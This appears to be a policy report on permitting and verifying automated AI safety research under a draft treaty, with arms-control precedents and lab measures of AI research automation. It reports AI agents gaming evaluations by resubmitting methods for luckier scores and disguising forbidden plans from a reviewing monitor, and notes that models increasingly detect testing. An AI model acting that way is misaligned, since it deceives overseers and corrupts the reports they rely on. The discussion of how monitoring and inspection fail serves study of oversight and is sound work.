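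Cost is probably the more important difference. Chen and colleagues estimated model charges at about $4 an hour per agent and paid their researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours each cost about $960, excluding chips, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. A laboratory could cheaply repeat the exercise for any failing it can measure.

### What inspectors would see

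The agents' work was itself automated AI research. An engineer could turn it into capability research by changing only the scoring program, so that it rewards better mathematics and general knowledge instead of using them only as a check. The model, the chips and the 30-minute jobs would stay the same.

Computing totals would not reveal this. An H200 runs at about the same speed as an H100, so 30 minutes at full speed is about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. The study's 1,601 methods would together have used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding the computing used to run the agents. That is less than a third of the amount at which the draft treaty would require approval for one run, and five such chips would be well within its allowance for undeclared clusters.

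An attested log could help if it identified the scoring program as well as the training jobs. Inspectors could approve one version of that program and use the log to see whether the laboratory had used any other. They would also need to change the ability check, because Chen and colleagues reject a method that makes a model worse at mathematics but not one that makes it better. For a treaty, the check should also flag a marked improvement, and someone should then examine what caused it.

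Even then, the laboratory could keep the retrained models, test their general ability on an unmonitored computer, and identify the methods that raised it. Inspectors could require the laboratory to delete rejected models, but an engineer who remembers the method can recreate one in half an hour. Scher also suggests having outsiders test models for unexplained gains in ability, but he warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a result could only prompt further investigation.

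The written record of the agents' aims is the most informative evidence, but it depends on the agents' honesty. Each short paper was frozen before the agent that wrote it saw a result, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the disguised plans reached the top three on its leaderboard. They still show that a laboratory could sincerely promise to do only permitted work while its agents misdescribed their work, and the agents in this study were not trying hard to escape notice.

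### The argument over automating safety work

Supporters of a slowdown who work at AI companies often want to use part of the extra time to automate alignment research. An Anthropic employee, speaking for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects automated alignment research to help a great deal with the shortage of time. The wish list in thezvi's newsletter post *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes much better interpretability, outside auditing and "tons of effort" on automating alignment research.

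The main public texts of 2026 do not settle whether limits on automated AI development would cover safety research. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter contains no restrictions and no exemption for safety research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. Read literally, "automated AI development" would include an agent that trains a model to be more honest.

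Amodei wrote in September that pacing means companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models while outside evaluators check, and that it "does not mean halting model training". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and better-run operations. None of his three steps, as he lists them, includes an exemption for safety research, and companies still training models would have little need for one.

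The question became more pressing in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds its own successors. His summary of the legislation has no separate rule for safety work, but a speed limit might well apply to the trial in which Sonnet 5 retrained the stronger Opus 4.8, because it was a small instance of one model shaping another.

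In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called the companies' plans for using AI in safety research "nebulous" and doubted that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even with such help. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty, has a more basic doubt about using AI for safety research. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, and that current training does not produce agents anyone could trust with the power to disempower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, has long argued that any AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. If he is right, permitting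 automated safety research would mean permitting the systems that a treaty should prevent.

Chen and colleagues have a partial answer. Tests decided whether a method worked, so their agents were useful without being trusted. This approach is limited to failings that people already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if no agent sabotages the work, it could contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading a developer to conclude wrongly that its next model is safe.

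Inspectors enforcing a permit for safety research can most easily check work that has a clear numerical score, but such work is also the easiest to convert into capability research, because an agent can pursue any score. People who want a halt care more about the open-ended questions of how a much stronger system would behave, but neither the inspectors nor the laboratory could readily tell good answers to those questions from bad ones.

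### The fear of a narrow exemption

Some researchers worry more about the safety work a strict rule would stop. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several objections to slowing down, including that working on capabilities teaches people things useful for alignment, and that safety research may go best shortly before a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study something close to it. On this view, a permit confined to small or old models would protect the least valuable safety research.

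A permit that makes researchers justify each project in advance can also keep them from discovering dangers they didn't anticipate. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says her team had to show that every question it asked AI companies had an obvious link to the risk of misaligned AI. As a result, it could ask only about dangers it already had in mind. She would prefer that everyone see all AI research and agree on bans as problems appear, though she concedes that companies and the US government would have to give up enormously valuable secrets.

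The AI Futures Project would not ask regulators to separate safety work from capability work, since it expects most research to be a mixture of the two. This expectation is a judgement rather than a measured result, but if it is right, an agreement needs conditions that limit the damage when permitted work also turns out to advance capabilities.

### One safety test and six conditions

Suppose a company's agents have found a way to make small models more honest. The company asks to train a new model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft treaty's limit, and describes the run as a safety test of whether the method still works at a much larger scale. The question is reasonable, but the run would also give the company a bigger model than its competitors may train. The draft treaty could allow the run as a carve-out under Article IV(4). A bounded permit would attach conditions that officials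 could not waive.

**Named teams.** The company easily meets this condition by listing 40 researchers and the models that will assist them. With the list, inspectors know whom to interview later, and the company will find it harder to move capability researchers quietly onto the project. But the company could run ten copies of a named model or ten thousand, so the permit would have to limit the computing that the AI agents use. The permit could also borrow a rule that AI Futures Project suggests for all AI research, under which companies would use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That would keep a company's newest model from working on its successor.

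Under a computing cap of 10^23 FLOP, the run would be 30 times too large. The company can fairly reply that small tests may mislead, but it could check its methods on larger models that already exist, as Chen and colleagues did, using a tiny fraction of the computing. To set the cap, drafters could adapt another suggestion from the AI Futures Project, which would start a safety allowance at about 5% of a company's computing because the public would be fine even if the company spent all of it on capabilities. The cap should cover all of a company's projects together, since more than 30 studies the size of the agents' would fit under 10^23 FLOP.

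The permit could require the company to use a published training recipe and add only the honesty method. A model built on an old recipe would be enough to answer the safety question and would be worth much less commercially. In the Sonnet 5 trial, which had a similar restriction, the agent could create training data but not new training methods, and it still came close to Anthropic's own result. But research often succeeds by changing methods. When the agents worked on jailbreaks, they switched to another kind of training that performed better, which a narrow list of approved methods would have prevented. Restricting agents to data is not a complete safeguard either because, as Scher notes, better training data can also make a model more dangerous.

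**Prior review.** Reviewers would ask why the test needs a new model, and why such a large one, much as the whaling court asked Japan to explain its catch. If suitable models already exist, the company has no good answer to the first question, and reviewers should refuse the run or reduce it. Agents work too fast for people to review every experiment, since about 150 methods in 48 hours is roughly one every 20 minutes. People would have to approve the aim, the data and the scoring program, and leave software to check each piece of code. They would also need access to the company's records, which outsiders do not reliably get. thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies promised evaluators "employee-like" access but have not given them all of it, because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

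**Publication.** Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the company would publish its results and nearly all its code, and auditors would rule on each request to withhold something. A company that hoped to profit from the run would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. If it lost interest for that reason, reviewers would have some evidence that its purpose was commercial. Publication works less well between states. The project designed its rule for American companies, and auditors would ensure that any capability gains were published. Under a treaty meant to stop such gains, publishing one would give it to every laboratory in the world. Scher proposes that researchers submit results to the authorities before publication. A treaty could combine the two approaches by requiring full disclosure to the joint inspectors and public release only of what they clear.

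The company promises not to use the model, or anything it learns from the test, in a larger training run. Inspectors can enforce the promise about the model by keeping it in a sealed facility and having it destroyed afterwards. They could partly enforce the promise about what the company learns by reviewing the code of large training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, as Scher suggests, but they would miss runs on secret chips. Taken literally, the ban would defeat the purpose of the test, because a method for making large models honest is valuable only if developers use it in large models. The permit would need an exception for the honesty method, and reviewers would have to make sure that the method did not also make models more capable before they allowed anyone to use it.

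## Three treaty terms that parties read in their own favour

Governments that apply a treaty's terms often gain from reading them generously. In 1990 Moscow argued that a limit on tanks did not cover tanks it had transferred to its navy. The treaty that bans chemical weapons makes an exception for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces released a drug aerosol in a theatre full of hostages. The treaty against nuclear tests forbids any "nuclear explosion" without defining the term, so governments still disagree about how small a release of nuclear energy must be to fall outside the ban.

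### Army divisions that joined the navy

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited them to a total of 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles and 40,000 pieces of artillery between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and also limited aircraft and helicopters. The Soviet Union could keep at most 13,150 of the tanks.

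Under Article III, every weapon of the listed kinds in the area counted except those still in manufacture, used only for research and development, kept in historical collections, awaiting disposal or export, or passing through. The article also exempted armoured vehicles belonging to organisations that kept internal security in peacetime, but not those organisations' tanks and guns. It had no exception for navies.

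The day before the signing, officials in Vienna exchanged books listing their forces unit by unit. The Soviet books showed that the High Command had moved three army divisions to the naval infantry and a new coastal-defence force, according to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website. Moscow did not count these units' equipment or armoured vehicles belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate its land-based nuclear missiles.

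| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Guns | Treatment after June 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Capped, and offset by equal cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Capped, and offset by equal cuts elsewhere |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Capped, but outside the count |

The two naval forces held 933 tanks between them, more than the Netherlands declared for its entire army (913). If Moscow had reached its limit and kept these tanks as well, it would have exceeded the limit by 7%.

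The Soviet reading had some basis. The negotiating mandate had excluded naval forces, and Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, maintained that this equipment belonged in a future naval treaty. Soviet diplomats classed the rocket forces' vehicles as internal-security equipment. But the mandate also covered land-based forces, and coastal-defence tanks were plainly based on land. If reassigning a division could take its tanks out of the count, any government could have avoided the limits by ordering such reassignments.

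All 21 other signatories rejected the claim, and the United States could withhold ratification. On 14 February 1991, the day Moscow submitted corrected figures that still omitted the disputed equipment, Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. According to FAS, when the Soviet foreign minister asked him in March to reconsider, Baker replied that 22 countries had signed and "only one has changed the rules".

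The Americans had been less sure of their case over a much larger movement of weapons. At first they suspected that the Soviet data understated holdings by 20,000 to 40,000 items. Most of the difference turned out to be equipment that, before signature, Moscow had destroyed, exported, converted or sent east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. By January 1991 American intelligence had reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. Moscow had used a geographical limit that everyone had accepted, so the others could not accuse it of a breach. They did obtain a political promise, outside the treaty, that it would destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals.

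In May 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. Moiseyev's offer became the settlement, and the US government's commentary in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains how it worked.

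On 14 June, at a special conference in Vienna, the Soviet Union pledged to cap the disputed forces at their existing size. It could keep the naval units' equipment, but it had to remove an equal number of weapons from its other forces: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns, on top of the cuts the treaty already required. Because the naval units kept 933 tanks, the other Soviet forces in the area could hold only 12,217. Moscow had to destroy or convert half of the extra tanks and guns within the treaty area. It could move the rest east if it destroyed or converted an equal number there.

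Under the compromise, the Soviets only had to remove the seats along one side of 753 armoured vehicles and weld in ammunition racks to turn them into a type the treaty did not limit. The rocket forces also kept 1,701 vehicles that did not count towards the limits. American officials accepted this exemption partly because they worried about who would guard Soviet nuclear weapons if the state weakened.

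Routine inspections still did not apply to the naval units, but challenge inspections did. Soviet negotiators reserved the right to refuse a challenge inspection in exceptional cases of national security, but conceded that systematic refusal would violate the undertaking.

Neither government gave up its reading of Article III. In the Soviet statement, the drafters used a new phrase, equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", to avoid settling whether the treaty limited the naval tanks. However, the statement provided that in future all such equipment based on land would count "irrespective of assignment", unless a text expressly exempted it. An AI agreement that caps computing would need a similar sentence, because a government can move chips from its army to its police or space agency far more easily than it can move a tank division.

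Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July. The dispute had formally been handled by the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, where all the signatories discussed disputes, but the group could not impose an answer, and Washington and Moscow settled the matter in private. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained about this. The settlement bound Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, until Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023.

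### A drug aerosol as law enforcement

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, so the convention's purpose test applies even to a drug that only puts people to sleep. One of the permitted purposes is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

The convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. It does not define law enforcement. If the word "including" means that law enforcement is wider than riot control, police may use some chemicals that are not riot control agents, as American states do in lethal injections. The convention does not specify which chemicals, or whether police may use them on a crowd.

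On 23 October 2002, Chechen militants with explosives took more than 800 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. Three days later, Russian special forces pumped an aerosol through the building and stormed it while the people inside were unconscious. The health minister said the substance was a derivative of fentanyl, a painkiller that slows breathing in large doses. British government scientists later found traces of two such drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* (Quinn, 2022). A US government statement in LatestLY's *Nations Vote 85-10 for Ban on Developing Aerosol Nerve Agents* (2021) put the number of dead hostages at 129.

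On either figure, the aerosol killed roughly one hostage in seven. By comparison, Thränert and Tucker (2007), in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, estimate that gas caused about a million casualties in the First World War, more than 90,000 of them fatal, or around 9%. The comparison is rough because soldiers had gas masks and some could leave the cloud, but it makes "non-lethal" a poor description of what happened.

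Russia argued that it had used an unlisted chemical to save hostages from armed terrorists, which is law enforcement by any ordinary definition. Not using the gas might have been worse, because the militants could have set off their bombs. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the decision to use the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, but it ruled against Russia for planning the rescue badly and not investigating it properly. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, so its judgment did not settle what the chemical treaty allowed.

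The OPCW did not settle the question either. No government publicly used the convention's procedures to accuse Russia of a breach, and several had reasons to leave the wording vague. Thränert and Tucker described growing US and Russian interest in incapacitating drugs, and judged that the convention did not deal with them clearly.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the narrowest reading. In a statement quoted by Dando (2020), it recalled that it had been alarmed in 2003 by police and military interest in such chemicals, and argued that riot control agents should be the only toxic chemicals police use as weapons. Switzerland raised the issue at a review conference in 2008. Australia joined it, followed later by the United States. US officials had come to suspect that other governments were using the exemption to conceal work on weapons.

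The sponsors avoided arguing over the word "including" by relying on a condition attached to the permitted purposes, that the type of chemical must fit the purpose. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had reported in 2018 that drugs acting on the central nervous system can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured dose and watches the patient's breathing, but an aerosol spreads unevenly through a room, so people near a vent inhale more than people farther away. A child or an asthmatic may die of a dose that leaves a healthy adult awake. Police also need everyone to lose consciousness before anyone can set off a bomb, which raises the dose required.

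The member states adopted this reasoning on 1 December 2021 in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*. They decided that aerosolised use of these drugs "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes", and that munitions specifically designed to harm people by releasing such an aerosol would be chemical weapons.

The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records a vote of 85 to 10 with 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against, and India, Pakistan, Indonesia and South Africa abstained. The rules require two-thirds of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions, so 64 votes would have been enough. If abstentions had counted, the proposal would have needed 86 votes and failed by one.

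### How much the 2021 decision binds

Even the decision's supporters described its legal force differently. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) stated that member states had forbidden such use in national law enforcement. Quinn's *OPCW* reports that South Korea, which had co-sponsored the text, considered that it created no obligations and only identified a common understanding.

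Opponents made the reverse complaint, that the decision amended the convention in practice while avoiding the proper procedure, as Jakob reports in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. An amendment needs votes from a majority of all members (97 of 193) and fails if any member votes against it, so Russia could have blocked one alone. Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, had argued in March, after the Executive Council first voted on the text, that its title showed it was not a decision (Shulgin (2021), *Explanation of Vote on Agenda Item 14*). In December he told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered, that about 10,000 substances might qualify, and that it would have no practical consequences.

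The sponsors answer that the decision does not amend the convention, which expressly lets its Conference take decisions on any question about the treaty that the Council brings to it. All members also accepted the condition on types and quantities when they joined, so applying it to one group of chemicals adds no new rule. Shulgin's figure of 10,000 substances matters less than it seems to, because the decision restricts only aerosols used by police. It does not affect hospitals, farms, drug companies or permitted protective research.

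But Russia has a respectable argument that it is not bound. Under the general law of treaties, a court interpreting a term takes into account any later agreement among the parties about its meaning. In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as such an agreement because some parties, notably Japan, had not supported them. A lawyer for Moscow could use the same reasoning about the 2021 vote, from which Russia and Iran formally dissociated themselves. The decision mainly means that a government using such an aerosol can no longer claim that the convention doesn't address the matter, and would have to explain why it rejected the reading that 85 states had adopted.

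The wording also does not cover a drug delivered by dart, or an aerosol that acts on another part of the body, for example by collapsing blood pressure. The vote closed one loophole but gave lawyers a more exact description of what remained outside the rule. The ICRC, which supported the decision, warned governments not to infer that everything outside it was acceptable.

### A nuclear explosion of almost nothing

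The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, obliges each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but does not define "explosion". The treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, signatories may not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

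The dispute over the word concerns physics as much as law. In a nuclear weapon, ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium or uranium until each atom that splits causes, on average, more than one other to split. The material is then supercritical, and the chain reaction grows. In a subcritical experiment, scientists squeeze the plutonium less, or use less of it, so that the reaction dies out. Some atoms still split and release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. Hydronuclear experiments fall between subcritical experiments and normal tests. The material goes supercritical for an instant and releases perhaps as much energy as a kilogram or so of TNT.

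During a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961, American scientists carried out dozens of hydronuclear experiments without regarding them as tests. In the early negotiations on the test ban, the nuclear powers wanted to allow yields ranging from a few pounds of TNT to hundreds of tonnes. Until it adopted a zero-yield policy in 1995, the United States called its low-yield blasts experiments, not explosions (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Under the zero-yield reading, any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction is an explosion, however little energy it releases. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the understanding of all the negotiating parties.

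No government publicly defends a looser reading, but some are suspected of acting on one in private, since a laboratory can call a hydronuclear shot an "experiment". The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* points out that a dispute over definitions can then become a dispute over intent. A hydronuclear shot would help a weapons programme only modestly. Liang, drawing on a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, lists its uses as safety tests, checks on computer codes and the validation of some simple fission designs. Larger tests, with yields of 100 to 1,000 tonnes, could improve warhead designs.

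### The charges against Russia and China

Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of conducting supercritical experiments. VCDNP (2026) explains that these "hydronuclear" experiments release energy and would violate a zero-yield ban. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) reports that the State Department repeated the charge in April 2025. Russia has consistently denied the charge and says it observes the treaty and its own moratorium. The United States has not published the evidence that would let outsiders decide. Asia Times reports that Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the test ban, called the claims about very low yields "unsubstantiated and highly debatable".

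The case against China has changed more. In 2019 the State Department thought China had "probably" carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not allege a violation. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden its activity by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

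China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume nuclear tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026) reported that a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests.

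Yeaw also said the event occurred at 09:18 GMT and had a seismic magnitude of 2.75. He estimated that its yield would have been about 10 tonnes if the device had been in close contact with hard rock (SpaceWar). The National Academies study found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the same signal could have come from a decoupled explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, takes the magnitude as proof of something far beyond a hydronuclear experiment, though Yeaw acknowledged that the seismic data could not establish the yield.

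Independent monitors did not confirm the charge. The test-ban organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors, which recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that these events were too far below that level to determine their cause from its data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal with strong compression waves, which can indicate an explosion. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the data come mainly from one good station, and NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the charge.

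The accusations against the two countries therefore differ in kind. If China set off a nuclear device with a yield of 10 or 300 tonnes, that was a nuclear explosion under any definition, so the only question is whether the event was a nuclear test. Whether the alleged Russian experiments were lawful depends on how a nuclear explosion is defined, and they may be far too small for the network to detect. An experiment that releases as much energy as a kilogram of TNT is 500,000 times smaller than Floyd's 500 tonnes. Seismologists can detect much smaller explosions at known test sites, where they can compare new signals with recordings of old explosions, but even there a 2020 study put the limit at a few tonnes of TNT or less.

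The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. Inspectors might then settle the Chinese case by finding a cavity or leaked radioactive gas. A hydronuclear shot in a sealed steel vessel would leave much less to find, so entry into force would not fully resolve the dispute over tiny yields.

### Why the test-ban dispute stays open

The facts of the tank dispute were hardly in question because Moscow had itself listed the disputed equipment. Once the other governments knew how many tanks there were, the parties could agree on equal cuts. At the Moscow theatre everyone could see that the drug had killed people, although secret research on such drugs would be much harder to find. In the test-ban dispute, a government accused of a tiny explosion can deny that anything happened, so it never has to defend its reading of the term.

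The tank dispute was settled in about seven months because the Soviet leadership wanted the treaty in force and Washington could withhold ratification until Moscow gave way. A government that had already ratified would have had less leverage. The sponsors of the 2021 decision had little leverage over Russia and needed 13 years from the first Swiss proposal.

Washington has less to bargain with over nuclear tests. The Trump administration has declared that it will not seek ratification of the test-ban treaty (Kimball, 2025), so it cannot trade ratification for Russian or Chinese openness. It can threaten to test, and American officials discussed doing so in 2020 to gain leverage in arms talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). But the threat is weakened because a general return to testing would probably teach Chinese weapons designers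 more than American ones, since China has carried out 45 known tests and the United States more than 1,000.

The chemical treaty's sponsors lacked leverage, but they had a Conference that could vote on what a term meant. The parties to the tank treaty had only a forum for discussion, but they needed no ruling because the two main powers struck a deal. Once the test ban enters into force, it will have a Conference and an Executive Council, which could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly approves. Until then, the organisation in Vienna can publish what its sensors recorded but cannot rule that a state has broken the ban.

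These three disputes tentatively suggest that either leverage or a body that can rule may be enough when the facts are clear, but that neither would help much when the facts are unclear. Even so, one of the three ended in a decision that Russia rejects. The disputes also suggest that better measurement would help the test ban more than a better definition would. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China work together to show that their underground experiments stay subcritical, for instance by letting each other's specialists observe with radiation detectors. The proposal does not require ratification or an agreed definition of "explosion", but each government would have to admit foreign specialists to a weapons laboratory. No such visits had been announced by the time Washington accused China.

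## Defining automated AI research

A permit for safety research would be an exception to a general rule that drafters have not yet written. "Automated AI research" has no settled meaning. During 2026 the leading companies published several measures of how much AI contributes to its own development, but these cover different things, such as the code a model writes, the tasks it can finish or how quickly new models improve.

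### What the laboratories measure

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the share well above 30%. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software that May. Even this figure is reported inconsistently. The Next Web covered the report under the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder under *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

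A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone. If AI agents add ten lines for every line that people write, their share is 91%, even if people write exactly as much as before. Some of the extra code may be tests and tools that nobody would have written by hand. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a nearly useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

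Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which rates the role AI plays in each task on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes, runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person in the loop. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. None of the measured work had reached AL5, where a model would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution on its own.

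Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. That makes the index easy to repeat, but an outsider would want to rate a sample of the same tasks independently. The results also depend heavily on the distinction between "close direction" and "supervision". *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, so about two-thirds of it was at AL3. A slightly looser reading of "supervises" could move much of that work into the 26%, and a stricter one could shrink that figure.

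OpenAI measures progress by comparing its systems to a human job. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human work.

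OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' requests. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The definition of an intern mentions tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so these longer tasks probably need at least as much help. The post describes all this as progress towards "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) but doesn't explain the abbreviation, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his weblog.

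### Twice as fast as what?

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on speed, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of AI research, rather than a faster supply of chips, must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, thinks it already has.

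Cotra relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to internal data and staff. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. thezvi gives these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. Cotra compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it. Neither period exactly matches the one in Anthropic's policy, and the choice of period could determine whether a company near the threshold crosses it.

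Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other developers a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate company analysis, including where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

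### Safety frameworks and proposed bans

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

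Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for the acceleration and automation of AI research. The first applies once developers have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The second applies to a model that can fully take over the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

A definition that applies only once a model can replace human researchers may apply too late. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic's policy at least addresses this by moving to a test based on the speed of research.

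Companies wrote their thresholds to trigger their own safeguards, not to serve as law. Each company decides whether it has reached its thresholds and may revise them. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research and depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure by companies.

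Proposals for bans usually have shorter definitions. In Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a red line that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Later that year, the campaign group ControlAI proposed prohibiting AIs from improving AIs, which would cover nearly everything the laboratories now report. Amodei's "speed limits" would prevent only "full" recursive self-improvement and so could leave a great deal of automation unrestricted.

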